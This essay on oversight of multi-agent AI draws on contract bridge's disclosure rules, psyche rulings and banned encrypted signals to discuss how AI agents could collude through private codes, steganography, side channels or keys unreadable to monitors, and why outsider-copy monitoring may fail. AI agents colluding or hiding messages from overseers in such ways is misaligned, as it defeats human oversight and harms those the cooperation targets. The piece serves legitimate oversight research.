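# Preventing AI agents from coordinating through conventions that humans cannot inspect: lessons from contract bridge

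## What a convention is and when it becomes secret

A convention is a shared rule that links a signal to a meaning, and it works because both sides follow it. Two people at a card table, or two programs negotiating a sale, can use a convention their overseer doesn't know to exchange messages that look ordinary but mean more to each other than to the overseer. This has become a practical problem because AI agents now trade, negotiate and divide up work by writing to one another, and reading their messages may not be enough to catch forbidden cooperation. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, points out that a pair with a shared convention can send text that is statistically the same as harmless chat and yet carries information nobody else can extract.

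Contract bridge players and officials have dealt with the human form of this problem since the 1920s. Partners have to tell each other about their cards in public, using a tiny vocabulary. The rules give them considerable freedom to invent codes, provided the opponents can find out what the codes mean. Deliberate signalling by any other means is treated as cheating.

### How bridge works

Four people play bridge in two partnerships, with partners facing each other. Each player receives 13 of the 52 cards and sees only those. They then play the cards in 13 rounds, called tricks. In each trick, every player plays one card, following the suit of the first card if possible. The highest card of that suit wins unless someone has played a trump, a card from the suit that outranks the others on that deal.

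An auction first settles which suit is trumps and how many tricks one side must win. Players take turns to make a call, which is a bid, a pass, a double or a redouble. A bid names a number of tricks and a trump suit (or no trumps), and each bid must outrank the one before. The auction ends when three passes in a row follow a bid. The side that made the last bid must win the tricks it promised, and whichever partner first named the suit of that bid becomes declarer. The other two players are the defenders. The defender on declarer's left plays the first card, called the opening lead, having seen only their own hand. Declarer's partner, the dummy, then lays all 13 cards face up and makes no more decisions, because declarer plays both hands.

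Partners need to communicate because the value of a hand depends on partner's hand. There are about 635 billion possible hands and only 35 bids to describe them with, and each bid rules out the ones below it. So players give bids meanings well beyond the literal ones. For instance, when one player opens with one no-trump, most partnerships use a reply of two clubs, which has nothing to do with clubs, to ask whether the opener holds four hearts or four spades. The defenders have a similar problem during play, since each can see dummy's cards but not partner's. A defender who can't win a trick still has to play a card, and can choose a high or low spare one to tell partner whether to continue that suit.

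Under *Law 73* (2024), partners may communicate during the auction and play "only by means of calls and plays", apart from exceptions that the laws authorise, and they must make them without emphasis, mannerism or inflection. (The older wording in *Communication, Tempo and Deception*, on the website of PZBS, the Polish bridge federation, ruled out only "undue" emphasis.) The opponents hear every call that partner hears, and they are entitled to know what it means.

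### Lewis's signalling game

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis explained how a signal with no meaning of its own can acquire one. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account of convention as arguably still the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells the original example. A sexton can see whether the British troops are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere can't see them, but he can act. The sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Revere goes home or rides out with the appropriate warning. Both want the same outcome, and neither cares which number of lanterns stands for which event, as long as they agree.

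In the general version, chance picks a state of the world, the sender sees the state and picks a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* gives the usual payoffs, in which both players get 1 if the act is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The defender with a spare card is playing almost exactly this game. There are two meanings ("continue this suit" and "stop") and two signals (a high card and a low one). Leaving aside players who ignore the card altogether, each partner has two possible rules, which give these payoffs:

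| | Partner reads high as "continue" | Partner reads low as "continue" |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays high for "continue" | 1 | 0 |
| Defender plays low for "continue" | 0 | 1 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are both equilibria, because neither player can do better by changing only their own rule. A defender who switched codes without telling their partner would see their payoff drop from 1 to 0. Any one-to-one mapping of meanings to signals is also an equilibrium if sender and receiver both follow it. The number of such mappings grows fast, from two here to six for the lanterns and 3,628,800 for ten meanings and ten signals. Real bridge players use both codes in the table and argue about their small technical advantages, but either code works.

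An onlooker who sees only the defender's cards cannot tell which of the two codes a pair is using if the two meanings come up equally often. The pair plays a high card half the time under either code, so an onlooker who starts at even odds between the codes will still be at even odds after a thousand deals. Unequal frequencies would help the onlooker. If defenders want the suit continued on 70% of deals, they play high cards 70% of the time under one code and 30% under the other, and an onlooker who knows the 70% figure can identify the code by counting high cards.

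Information from outside the signal helps far more. In this idealised game, an onlooker can identify the code from one look at the defender's hand after the deal, or at what partner did next, but only because the onlooker already knows that there is a code and that it uses the height of the card. Someone who also had to find the relevant feature would have a much harder time.

Whether the code is secret depends on who knows the rule, not on the code being arbitrary. On Lewis's definition (slightly simplified), a regularity is a convention in a population if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, wants conformity given that the others conform, and would have wanted some alternative regularity if the others had followed that one instead. All this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The population can be two people,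 and the definition doesn't mention onlookers, so a pair of cheats can have a convention in Lewis's sense even if nobody else knows it. Disclosure means telling opponents or overseers what a signal means to the partner who receives it. They then know the rule but don't have to follow it.

Partners don't have to agree on a convention in words. In David Hume's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without any promise. Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of their situation. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that Brian Skyrms later dropped this assumption and replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, either of which can change the sender's and receiver's rules until they match. Chance can then determine which code a population ends up with.

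This matters for bridge, where a "partnership understanding" covers anything partners know about the meaning of each other's bids and plays, including implicit understandings that grew out of repeated play. It matters at least as much for learned agents, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. We can say that two such agents share a code without deciding whether they have beliefs or intentions.

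### Four situations

Disclosed conventions are ordinary and healthy. The two-club reply is disclosed because the opponents know what it means or can ask. Similarly, two AI scheduling agents would be using a disclosed convention if they shortened their messages to numeric codes and gave the overseer an accurate codebook.

A private code is a convention that only the partners know, and they can use it over the permitted channel itself. Suppose a bridge pair tells the opponents that a certain bid shows a strong hand, while privately using it to show a strong hand with short hearts. The bid is legal and the bidder makes it in a normal voice, but the opponents know only half of its meaning. Denamganaï built an AI example in a simulated market, where sellers could post short remarks for one another to read. Two of them had a private instruction that tied an incidental feature of one seller's wording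 to the other's next price. Everybody else saw small talk about the market. The researcher supplied that code, so the experiment doesn't show that the sellers would have invented one. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography.

A private code can also use a side channel, which is any way of passing information other than the permitted one, such as a cough or the angle at which a player puts down a card. Bridge players joke about the "Chicago convention", in which a cheat with a dreadful hand asks after partner's aunt in Chicago and partner replies that she died last week. Both now know that their hands are bad, so they claim to have been dealt 12 and 14 cards and throw in the deal. After what it called the "awful discovery in 2015" of apparent illicit signalling by world-class players, the World Bridge Federation's Laws Committee observed that playing at a physical table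 involves many manual tasks and that players should perform them in a uniform way. For AI agents, the timing of their actions might be a side channel if the overseer logs only the text.

Tacit coordination arises when each party adapts to what the other does or is likely to do. It needs no code because the parties send no messages. Two defenders may look at the same dummy, see that declarer will soon run a long suit, and each decide to take their winning tricks at once, without signalling. If one of them draws a conclusion about partner's hand from partner's choice of card, they are back to signalling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies an AI version through what game theorists call focal points, options that stand out enough for separate parties to converge on them. Agents with different prompts, or different partial views of a task, may face many equally valid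 actions and succeed only if they pick the same one. Pricing algorithms that each learn not to undercut the other are an undesirable example of tacit coordination.

### Which cooperation counts as collusion

People who deploy several agents together usually want them to cooperate, so cooperation alone doesn't make any of these situations bad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists two ways agents can fail to cooperate, miscoordination and conflict, along with the danger of AI collusion, which it defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Collusion between people is usually secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and it typically also breaks a law, a rule or an ethical standard.

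Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why the older sense fits AI badly. It may be hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. The usual distinction between explicit and tacit collusion depends on whether the parties communicate. That distinction may be less clear for programs, which can coordinate because of a common cause, such as shared training, without exchanging messages. The textbook cases also involve rivals who come to cooperate, whereas AI agents might have had compatible goals from the start, though not goals that anyone wanted them to pursue together.

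"Unwanted" doesn't specify by whom, so a narrower definition of collusion is more useful for comparing rules. Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others and that the rules or the overseer forbid. Harm alone isn't enough, because bridge partners are supposed to harm their opponents by bidding well. Secrecy isn't required either. Two sellers who openly agree on a price are colluding, even though a monitor (a person or program that reads agents' messages or actions to find forbidden coordination) may well catch them. Bridge officials mostly need to know whether a pair has explained its methods, but a market regulator who understood every message would still have to decide whether the cooperation was acceptable.

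This is also why banning all private shorthand would be a crude remedy. Denamganaï notes that agents that adapt to each other drift away from shared language anyway, and regards this drift as the benign version of a secret convention. An overseer has to distinguish useful shorthand from a code that serves a forbidden purpose, even though the two can look equally strange.

### What bridge and AI oversight have in common

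Bridge partners and AI agents are alike in three ways. Their messages are public, at least to the overseer. Each party has private information that its partner would like to have: a hand of cards in bridge, and data, goals or instructions for AI agents. The same partners also meet repeatedly, which gives them time to develop understandings that a newcomer lacks.

The most obvious difference between bridge players and AI agents is the size of their vocabulary. A bridge player has 38 possible calls, counting pass, double and redouble, and never more than 13 cards to choose from. An official can list every legal signal and ask a pair to explain each one. Nobody can do that with English, because an agent can word the same remark in any number of acceptable ways. Bridge authorities can also require players to put down their cards in a uniform way, because how they do it was never supposed to matter.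 Requiring language models to use uniform wording would take away much of their usefulness.

At every bridge table, the opponents also have a reason to watch for secret signals, because they lose if one gets past them, and they see the whole exchange. By contrast, customers who overpay because two selling agents have coordinated will generally never see the agents' messages.

Bridge partners are separate people who have to build their understandings over time, whereas two AI agents may be copies of one model, with the same habits of interpretation from the first message. *Convention for One Thought* argues that even a single person can develop conventions, in the form of arbitrary patterns that coordinate past and future selves. Copies of a model seem at least as well placed to do so. They may not even need signals. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a near-duplicate could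 decide to cooperate because the other will probably make the same choice.

Copying also helps the overseer. An overseer who has kept the prompts can put a copy of a language model in the partner's place, without the partner's secrets, and see whether it reacts to a message in the same way. A tournament director can't do this with a bridge player. The copy acts as an outsider, an agent that receives the same messages without the private code. The weakness, as Denamganaï acknowledges, is that a fresh copy has the same weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it learned in training. If the convention is in the weights, the copy may have it too.

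## Bridge's duty to disclose every partnership understanding

Bridge deals with private codes mainly by requiring partners to disclose them. Law 40, which PZBS's *Partnership Understandings* prints in full, requires each partnership to make its understandings available to its opponents. These include understandings the partners discussed and those they reached "implicitly through mutual experience or awareness". Players may make any call without announcing it in advance, provided it isn't based on an undisclosed partnership understanding.

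The current Laws of Duplicate Bridge date from 2017, and the World Bridge Federation still listed them among its regulations in June 2026. According to the English Bridge Union, the federation has updated Laws 73 and 89, with effect from January 2024. A new edition is in preparation. In *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2027*, Kelso (2022) invited proposals on behalf of the federation's Laws Committee, which expected to revise mostly the wording and layout of the laws rather than their substance.

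Law 40 leaves the practical details to a "Regulating Authority", usually a national federation. England's authority publishes a Blue Book for players and a White Book mainly for tournament directors, the officials who rule on disputes. Most of the detail below comes from its regulations.

### Disclosure at the table

In England, each pair must have two identical, fully completed system cards and offer them to the opponents at the start of each round, before anyone bids. The card sets out what the pair's bids, doubles, leads and signals mean. Pairs may use names only for the best-known methods. The English Bridge Union's *Blue Book* (2024) does not allow "Modified X" as a description, and it bars the name "Ghestem" altogether because players use that name for many different versions of a two-suited bid. The card must also list the pair's habits, such as opening weaker hands in third position.

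During the auction, the bidder's partner warns the opponents about calls with special meanings. For a few common ones, the partner announces the meaning aloud in a short set phrase. Under the 2024 regulations of CBAI, the Irish national association, a player whose partner opens one no-trump announces the strength of the partner's hand, for instance "12–14". (Players measure strength in points. A jack counts 1, a queen 2, a king 3 and an ace 4, so an average hand has 10.) For other such calls the partner gives an alert, normally by showing a card. The opponents then know that the call has a special meaning, but they have to ask what it is.

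The opponents can then ask about the call when it is their turn. The English Bridge Union recommends asking "What does that call mean?", since a narrower question can get a correct but incomplete answer. The reply has to include everything the player knows from agreements or experience with this partner, but it can leave out inferences that any bridge player could draw.

The opponents have a right to know the partnership's understanding, but not the player's hand. If a player forgets the system and makes the wrong bid, but partner explains the system correctly, the opponents get no redress. They are entitled to redress if partner explains the system wrongly and this damages them. Under the Laws, a director who can't tell whether the bid or the explanation was wrong must presume it was the explanation.

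Disclosure is awkward because partner also hears the explanations. If a player hears partner explain a bid and realises they had forgotten what it meant, they must explain partner's later calls according to the true system but choose their own calls as if they hadn't noticed the mistake. If partner's explanation is wrong, the player can't correct it immediately, because that would reveal the mistake to partner during the auction. A player whose side wins the auction corrects the explanation before the opening lead, while a defender waits until the end of the hand. If the correction comes early enough, the director may let the other side change its last call.

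Questions can leak information in the same way. Asking "Does that really show clubs?" reveals something about the questioner's clubs to their partner. Under the English regulations, players should therefore word questions neutrally, and those who claim that they always ask should be strict about doing so.

Opponents harmed by a missing or wrong explanation can get an adjusted score. Under Law 40, the director adjusts the score if the missing information was crucial to an opponent's choice and the opponent suffered for it. But players have some duty to protect themselves, so an experienced player who hears an implausible explanation and doesn't ask again, when it was safe to do so, may lose the right to redress.

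### What "no agreement" can honestly mean

Two strangers playing together can truthfully say that they have no agreement about an auction they never discussed, but regular partners rarely can, because they have seen each other's choices in similar positions. Under Law 40, what they learned from those choices is part of their methods. The English Bridge Union says that "no agreement" and "random" are unlikely to be adequate descriptions from regular partners. It also rejects "attitude or count, depending on what we think is needed" as an account of an experienced pair's signals. (Attitude signals show whether a player likes a suit, and count signals show how many cards the player has in it.) The partners evidently have some way of knowing which signal is needed, and their opponents are entitled to know what it is.

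An honest answer may have to be incomplete. Suppose a pair has agreed that a certain jump to the four level shows spades after partner opens one no-trump, but has never discussed what the jump means if an opponent bids in between. The union wants the player to say that the jump would show spades without the opponent's bid, but that the pair hasn't discussed what it means after one. The player must not add "I'm taking it as spades", because the opponents aren't entitled to the player's guess about partner's hand.

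In *Partnership Agreements*, Stevenson goes through the excuses players give for not explaining their bids fully. One is that an agreement needs no explanation because everyone knows it. Nearly everyone uses the two-club reply to one no-trump to ask about hearts and spades, but Stevenson knows three partnerships that use it for something else, so opponents still need to know what this pair does. Another excuse is that the pair never discussed the bid. But partners who agree on a familiar package of methods have also implicitly agreed on the methods that normally come with it. Some players say that a full answer would give partner information. Stevenson replies that the laws allow this but forbid partner to use the information.

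Stevenson, writing under an earlier edition of the Laws, says just as firmly that a player who tries to help by inventing an agreement also breaks the law, because the opponents then rely on an agreement that doesn't exist.

A pair that uses a method is responsible for explaining it clearly. In Ireland, the CBAI requires the user of a convention to show that the explanation was clear enough, and resolves any doubt against them. English directors likewise give the opponents the benefit of the doubt when a pair's system cards are inaccurate, omit an implicit understanding or disagree with each other. This is sensible, because only the pair could have known what to write.

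### When a bluff stops being a surprise

The rule about implicit understandings is hardest to apply to bluffs. A psychic bid, or psyche, is a deliberate and gross misstatement of a hand's strength or suit length. The English Bridge Union's *2022 White Book* (2022) calls it a legitimate ploy as long as it surprises the bidder's partner as much as the opponents. Law 40 applies the same test to any departure from the announced system, which is allowed if the player's partner has "no more reason than the opponents" to be aware of it.

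Suppose a pair's system card defines an opening bid of one spade as showing at least 11 points and at least five spades. Over some months, one of the two has opened one spade 20 times. Fifteen of those bids matched the card, and the other five were psychic bids, made with about 3 points and two spades.

The partner now has good reason to think that roughly one in four of these openings is a bluff. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of the rate (a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%), but they rule out a rate near zero. New opponents have only the card and the knowledge that psyches are legal, so suppose they allow a 1% chance of one.

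On the next deal the player opens one spade again. The partner holds 13 points and four spades, which is normally plenty for game, a contract high enough to earn a large bonus. But the opponents have also been bidding as if they had good cards, and there are only 40 points in the pack. If this combination of cards and bids is three times as likely when the opening is psychic as when it is genuine, the partner's starting odds of 5 to 15 on a psyche become 15 to 15, or 50%. Someone in the partner's seat who had only the system card to go on would start with odds of 1 to 99 and end with 3 to 99, or about 3%.

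That difference is enough to change the partner's decision. Teams of four score in International Match Points (IMPs), based on how their result on a deal compares with the result on the same deal at another table. Suppose bidding game instead of passing gains 6 IMPs if the opening is genuine and loses 8 if it is a psyche. Bidding is then right if the chance of a psyche is below 6/14, or about 43%.

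| | Player relying on the system card | Regular partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a psyche at the start | 1% | 25% |
| Chance after seeing the same cards and bids | 3% | 50% |
| Average gain from bidding game | 5.6 IMPs | −1 IMP |
| Better choice | Bid game | Pass |

The figures for the auction are invented, but the mechanism is general. Both players are allowed to reason from their own cards and the opponents' bids. The regular partner passes only because of the five earlier psyches, which the opponents don't know about. Concealing this history can hurt the opponents even if the partner never allows for a bluff. For example, an opponent with long spades may give up on the suit after hearing one spade, but would have persisted if the convention card had listed the bid as a bluff one time in four.

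Nobody has set the number of psyches at which a surprise becomes an understanding. Under Law 40, repeated deviations create implicit understandings, which become part of the pair's methods and which the pair must disclose. Under the English rule, a player who thinks, from experience of the partnership, that their partner may have departed from the system must tell the opponents. By that standard, the pair in the example probably had something to disclose after the second or third psyche, even if they had never discussed it and well before anyone could have estimated the rate at 25%.

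Because the test compares what the partner knows with what the opponents know, its result can depend on who the opponents are. Club regulars who know the player's habits may be just as surprised by a psyche as the partner is, but the same psyche against visitors, who don't know those habits, could rest on a concealed understanding.

Even if the partner in the example tells the opponents about the bluffs, an English director may still punish the pair for playing an illegal method, though not the partner for allowing for the bluffs, because the English Bridge Union forbids systematic psyching of any kind. A pair also can't have an agreement that protects it from its own psyches. For instance, some pairs double three no-trumps to tell partner not to lead the suit the doubler has bid, but they may not do so when that bid was a psyche. In practice, then, players must bluff rarely enough that their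 partners don't come to expect it.

### Fielding

The director at the next table has usually seen none of those 20 openings. The partners may not have counted them, and neither is likely to volunteer that they have a secret understanding. So English directors judge by what the partner did. If the partner appears to allow for the psyche, the director treats the pair as having "fielded" it and infers a concealed understanding.

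The director judges a call by what players of similar ability would have done with the same cards after the same auction, and doesn't need proof of an agreement or of bad intent. In the example, the partner passed with 13 points and four spades. If nearly all such players would have bid game, or at least raised spades, the pass is strong evidence that the partner knew something they wouldn't have known.

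Sometimes the peers would have known too. The White Book gives the case of a player who asks how many aces partner has, is told three, and already holds three. The pack has only four, so partner has made a mistake, and anyone may act on that. Similarly, if the opponents' explained bids promise 27 of the pack's 40 points and the opener's partner holds 13, the opener must have none, and the partner can pass without any secret knowledge.

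The union sorts psyches, and the smaller deliberate misstatements it calls deviations, into three grades:

| Grade | What the director finds | What happens to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Nothing untoward, as in most cases | It stands |
| Amber | Some evidence of a concealed understanding, but not enough on its own | It stands, unless there is a second similar case |
| Red | Enough evidence of a concealed understanding | The director adjusts it and adds a penalty |

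Two similar amber psyches automatically become red, and the director adjusts the score on all such deals in that session. If both partners psyche on the same deal, the director will probably classify it as at least amber. Players can ask the director to record a psyche without accusing anybody, which gives later directors a record to compare against. The psycher's partner can also explain their actions in writing. A partner who failed to raise and offers no explanation must expect the director to rule that they fielded the psyche.

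Under the 2022 rules, a pair could not keep a good result from a red psyche. If the opponents had scored 60% or better on the deal, or gained 3 IMPs or more, they kept that result. Otherwise the director cancelled it and awarded average plus to the opponents and average minus to the pair, normally 60% and 40%, or plus and minus 3 IMPs. The standard additional penalty was 1 victory point in events that used victory points, and 25% or 6 IMPs in other events. A pair that had gained 8 IMPs with its psyche would therefore lose 3 on the deal and another 6 as a penalty, leaving it 17 IMPs worse off than before the ruling.

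The rules have changed since then. *2024 White Book*, a notice on the English Bridge Union's forum for directors, mentions a possible different adjustment for an illegal agreement, "not always '40/60'". The union's *White Book Changes 2025* (2025) then moved score adjustments and penalties into their own section.

Adjusting the score is fair to the opponents but does little to deter concealment. A pair that hides an understanding only has to give back its gain if a director notices, and keeps it if nobody does. The added penalty leaves a caught pair worse off, though a pair that is rarely caught could still gain overall. Exchanging prearranged signals by forbidden means, "the gravest possible offense" under Law 73 as quoted by the WBF Laws Committee, can lead to suspension.

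### What players and directors need to know

Disclosure by question and answer works only if players can say what they know. Much of what long-time partners know about each other is a feel for each other's habits. The player in the example may think of their partner as "a bit wild" without ever having worked out that the wildness comes in one-spade openings. In that case, no question at the table will reveal the 25% figure. A learned agent could have even more trouble disclosing its habits, since it may be unable to describe them accurately.

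The test for fielding avoids this problem by relying on conduct, but conduct often has more than one explanation. In an example from the White Book, a player holding only clubs makes a bid that shows spades and diamonds, having forgotten what it means. An opponent doubles. The partner has four spades and two diamonds and should choose spades, but passes. The bidder may have flinched on hearing the explanation, in which case the partner has used information from a side channel. Or the bidder may often forget the convention, in which case the pair is really playing the bid as "spades and diamonds, or clubs" and hasn't disclosed it. The two explanations lead to different rulings. If the partner has three spades and three diamonds instead, passing is reasonable with that hand, so it gives the director much less evidence of either.

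The English Bridge Union has dropped the automatic adjustment for mistakes of this kind. The director now tries to work out what the understanding really was. This seems fairer to forgetful players, although it requires more of the director than a comparison with normal play.

Even for psyches, the comparison depends on knowing what normal play is. Directors can consult other players of the same standard about an ordinary auction, but normal play is harder to establish when the system is unusual and has few players, or when the player's judgement is merely eccentric. A second suspicious pass is weaker evidence than it would be if the two occasions were independent, because a timid player is likely to be timid both times. Suppose that one innocent player in ten would make such a pass. With independent occasions, an innocent player would do it twice running only once in a hundred times, which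 would support the rule that two ambers make a red, but the actual chance is higher. Directors can rule that a player has fielded a psyche without determining what the player was thinking, and the White Book concedes that some players may be "understandably upset" by such a ruling.

### Why some disclosed systems are still illegal

A full explanation doesn't help opponents much if they have no time to work out a response. In Irish pairs events, a round of two deals lasts at most 17 minutes, including the move to the next table. At the start of the round, each pair must tell its opponents about any unusual openings, and the opponents must agree on a defence then because they can't discuss one once the auction has begun. For this reason, the Laws let regulators ban some methods however well the pair explains them.

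Law 40 lets regulators allow, forbid or attach conditions to "special partnership understandings", meaning those that a significant number of players in the tournament might not readily understand and anticipate. Unless the regulator decides otherwise, any call with an artificial meaning counts as one. Law 40 also requires both partners to play the same methods, though their style and judgement may differ, so the opponents have only one system to learn.

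England permits different methods at different levels of competition. Ireland's CBAI classifies systems by colour, with a separate category, "Highly Unusual Methods", for methods such as an opening pass that promises a good hand or an opening bid that shows either length or shortage in the same suit. It also labels some individual bids "Brown Sticker", including many weak opening bids that don't promise length in any known suit, and bans these bids from matches of fewer than 16 deals. Ireland forbids psyching a conventional opening bid, but England has no rule against psyching even the strongest artificial opening.

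People who design systems can fairly complain that such rules stifle invention. The regulator can reject a better way of describing hands even if the pair who found it is willing to explain every detail. The English approval process strengthens the complaint. According to the English Bridge Union, anyone who wants permission for a new method must supply a logical defence to it, and the committee favours methods that aren't especially difficult to defend against. An inventor may reasonably value a method because it is difficult to defend against. Experiments are also slow, because applications normally have to arrive by the end of February for a change in August.

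The reply is that a new method can win either because it describes hands better or because opponents haven't prepared for it. These are hard to tell apart over two deals against strangers, and letting pairs win the second way would reward them for being obscure. Regulators therefore allow more methods in longer matches and stronger events, where opponents have time to prepare. They can also expect more of opponents as a method becomes familiar. For example, the World Bridge Federation's *WBF Systems Policy* has, since January 2025, barred players in the federation's events from using written defences to the Multi, an opening bid that in its usual form conceals which major suit the player holds. Players now have to remember their defences to it.

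This reply justifies restrictions in short rounds better than it justifies permanent bans. If opponents have had a description and a defence weeks ahead and still lose to a method, the method is probably just good. But preparation only helps against a method that opponents can decode once they know the rule, and encrypted signals are designed to prevent that. England may be moving towards shorter rules. *Blue Book 2026* (2025), a notice on the union's forum, promised a "slimmed-down" edition covering alerts, announcements and permitted agreements.

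## Encrypted bridge signals: public rules, unreadable messages

Two defenders can tell declarer exactly how their signals work and still stop declarer from reading them, if the meaning depends on a fact that both defenders know and declarer doesn't. Bridge players call these encrypted signals, and most authorities ban them even when the pair fully discloses its method.

### A signal with a key

Suppose South is declarer and during the auction denied holding the king of spades. Dummy doesn't have it either, so West or East must. Each defender can tell which by looking at their own cards, but declarer knows only that one of them has it.

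The defenders announce that the meaning of their signals depends on this king:

| Message to partner | West holds the king | East holds the king |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue this suit" | High card | Low card |
| "Stop" | Low card | High card |

Partner and declarer both know the table, but only partner knows which column applies and can read the card. If the king is equally likely to be in either hand, a high card is equally likely to mean "continue" or "stop", so declarer learns nothing from the card about which message was sent. The king's position is the key, the extra fact needed to read the message.

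Declarer often has some idea where the king is. For instance, if West opened the bidding, West probably has most of the missing high cards. Suppose West has the king 70% of the time, and the two messages are equally common. Over 100 deals, West has the king 70 times, and the defenders send 35 high cards for "continue" and 35 low cards for "stop". East has it the other 30 times, and they send 15 low cards for "continue" and 15 high cards for "stop". Declarer therefore sees 50 high cards, of which 35 mean "continue".

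One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. After seeing the card, declarer's remaining uncertainty is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3, or about 0.88 bits, so declarer has learned about 0.12 bits of a one-bit message. Even this small amount raises declarer's chance of guessing the message correctly from 50% to 70%.

All this assumes that the message has nothing to do with who holds the king. The key also becomes less secure with use. If partner's play reveals the message, declarer can compare it with the signal card to work out who holds the king, which may be worth a trick. And if a defender sends two signals with the same key, declarer can tell whether the messages were the same without knowing what either one was.

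### Winkler's proposals

Peter Winkler, a cryptographer who later taught mathematics and computer science at Dartmouth College, extended the idea from signals to bidding. In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence, Part I*, part of a 1981 series for *Bridge Magazine*, he credited a writer named Benjamin with publishing encrypted signals in 1977, three years before Winkler's first article on them.

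Winkler calls the king in the example above a passive key, because the defenders got it from their opponents without any effort. Partners can also try to create an active key. In his simplest example, three players, A, B and C, receive one card each from a pack of king, queen and jack. A has the king, guesses that B has the queen, and announces "I hold either the king or queen." If B does have the queen, B says "So do I". A and B then know who has which card, but C, who holds the jack, doesn't. If B has the jack, the attempt fails and A sends no secret.

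Bridge players have too few bids to use any solely for making keys, so Winkler looked for bids that were useful anyway. One player opens one spade, and partner raises with a bid that promises the ace or king of spades. If the opener holds the other card, the two now share a key. If the opener next bids four diamonds, the bid shows strength in diamonds when the opener has the spade king, but weakness when the opener has the spade ace. Partner, who holds the other card, can tell which. The opponent who makes the opening lead wants to attack a weak suit but can't tell whether diamonds is one. That opponent may still pick the right suit by luck, and Winkler concedes that encryption is "helpless against good guessers".

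In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence, Part II*, Winkler extends this to "system encryption", in which a pair has two complete bidding systems and an early key decides which one it uses. Winkler didn't think anybody could take this seriously yet. Even the simpler methods may rarely come up. In *Encrypted bidding*, a forum thread that DinDIP started in 2010, an English player who had tried them reported that the pair seldom managed to establish a key.

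### When partners can make a secret in public

The three-card trick works only half the time. Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff (1990), in *Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards*, took up Winkler's idea and asked when partners can make it work every time. In their setup, Alice wants to send Bob one secret bit. Eve hears everything they say, knows their methods and has unlimited computing power. Bob must always learn the bit, and what Eve hears must not change her chance of guessing it.

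Without cards, this is impossible. Bob starts with no information that Eve lacks, so she can draw the same conclusion from the conversation. Bob could toss coins to decide what to say, but Eve can try every sequence of tosses that fits what she has heard and still learn whatever he learns.

A random deal gives each player some private information. Alice gets *a* cards, Bob *b* and Eve *c*. The simplest protocol then goes like this:

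1. Alice picks at random one card that she holds and one that she doesn't, and names the two without revealing which is hers.
2. If Bob has the other card, he says so. Eve now knows that Alice and Bob have one card each, but both ways round are equally likely.
3. If Bob doesn't have it, Eve must. They all now know where both cards are, so they set them aside and start again with the rest.

Once Alice and Bob have found a pair, they have a key. Alice announces the secret bit as it is if she has the lower card, and the opposite bit if she has the higher one. The defenders' signal uses the same trick.

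Each failed attempt uses up one of Eve's cards and one card from the player who proposed the pair. If the partner with more cards always makes the proposal, Eve runs out first as long as *a* and *b* are at least 1 and *a* + *b* is at least *c* + 2. Bridge defenders meet this condition once dummy's cards are on the table, since they have 26 cards and declarer has 13. During the auction, each side has 26 cards, so the bidders are two cards short of meeting it. That doesn't rule out a secret, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fischer and colleagues also describe a protocol that works when each partner has any fixed fraction of the deck, however small, provided the deck is large enough.

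They also prove that no protocol can always succeed if Alice's and Bob's hands would have a card in common less than half the time when dealt from two separate, identical decks. In Winkler's small example, each player gets one card from a three-card deck, so the chance is a third and no protocol can always succeed. For two bridge hands the chance is about 99%, so this limit doesn't apply.

Real defenders are much worse off than Alice and Bob, who can talk for as long and reveal as many of their cards as they like. A defender has 13 cards to play, and playing the wrong one may lose a trick. The proof also assumes that the deal looks random to Eve, whereas declarer has learned something about the hands from the auction. Alice also has to choose at random which cards to name, because if she always named the lowest card she held and the lowest she lacked, she could give away her entire hand.

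### Who bans encrypted signals, and why

The World Bridge Federation has banned encrypted signals since at least its 2000 policy. Its 2023 policy covers signals whose messages are hidden from declarer "because of some key available only to the defenders". The Bridge Federation of India's 2022 policy applies the same wording to every category of bridge event in India. According to Bridge Club Live's *Permitted Leads, Signals and Discards*, nearly every authority bans encrypted signals, including the English Bridge Union.

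New Zealand has one too. *Encrypted Signals* (2020), by Brad Johnston on the national association's website, explains it with a key based on length. Declarer has shown exactly six hearts and dummy has two, which leaves five for the defenders, so one defender must have more than the other. They could agree that the defender with more hearts will signal normally and the other will signal in reverse.

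The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) defines encrypted signals as those in which the ordering of the cards depends on information known only to the defenders. Under its 2025 charts, they are "never allowed", whether a defender is leading, following suit or discarding.

Neither the WBF nor the ACBL gives a reason alongside its ban, though the ban would fit the WBF policy's general aim of letting people play against unfamiliar systems "without material disadvantage". In *Encrypted Signals*, a forum thread started by the user 32519 in 2012, a player called aguahombre gives the usual explanation that declarer may be unable to work out the key even if the defenders disclose their methods properly.

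Some players also worry about cheating. A contributor to *What's the problem with encrypted signals?* (2014) argued that nobody could catch cheats who encrypted their signals. Another replied that players could easily check the rule after the deal. The reply seems right for signals that show how many cards a player holds, since everyone can count the cards afterwards and see who had the key. Signals that express a preference are harder to check because they depend on the defender's judgement.

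### The case for allowing them

Winkler mainly argues that players must disclose their agreements but not what they can deduce from their own cards. If you hold three aces and partner shows one, you know which ace it is, and no law makes you tell the opponents. Decades later, the cover of Winkler's *Bridge at the Enigma Club* (2010) still described the methods as complying fully with the Laws, but warned that many jurisdictions ban them.

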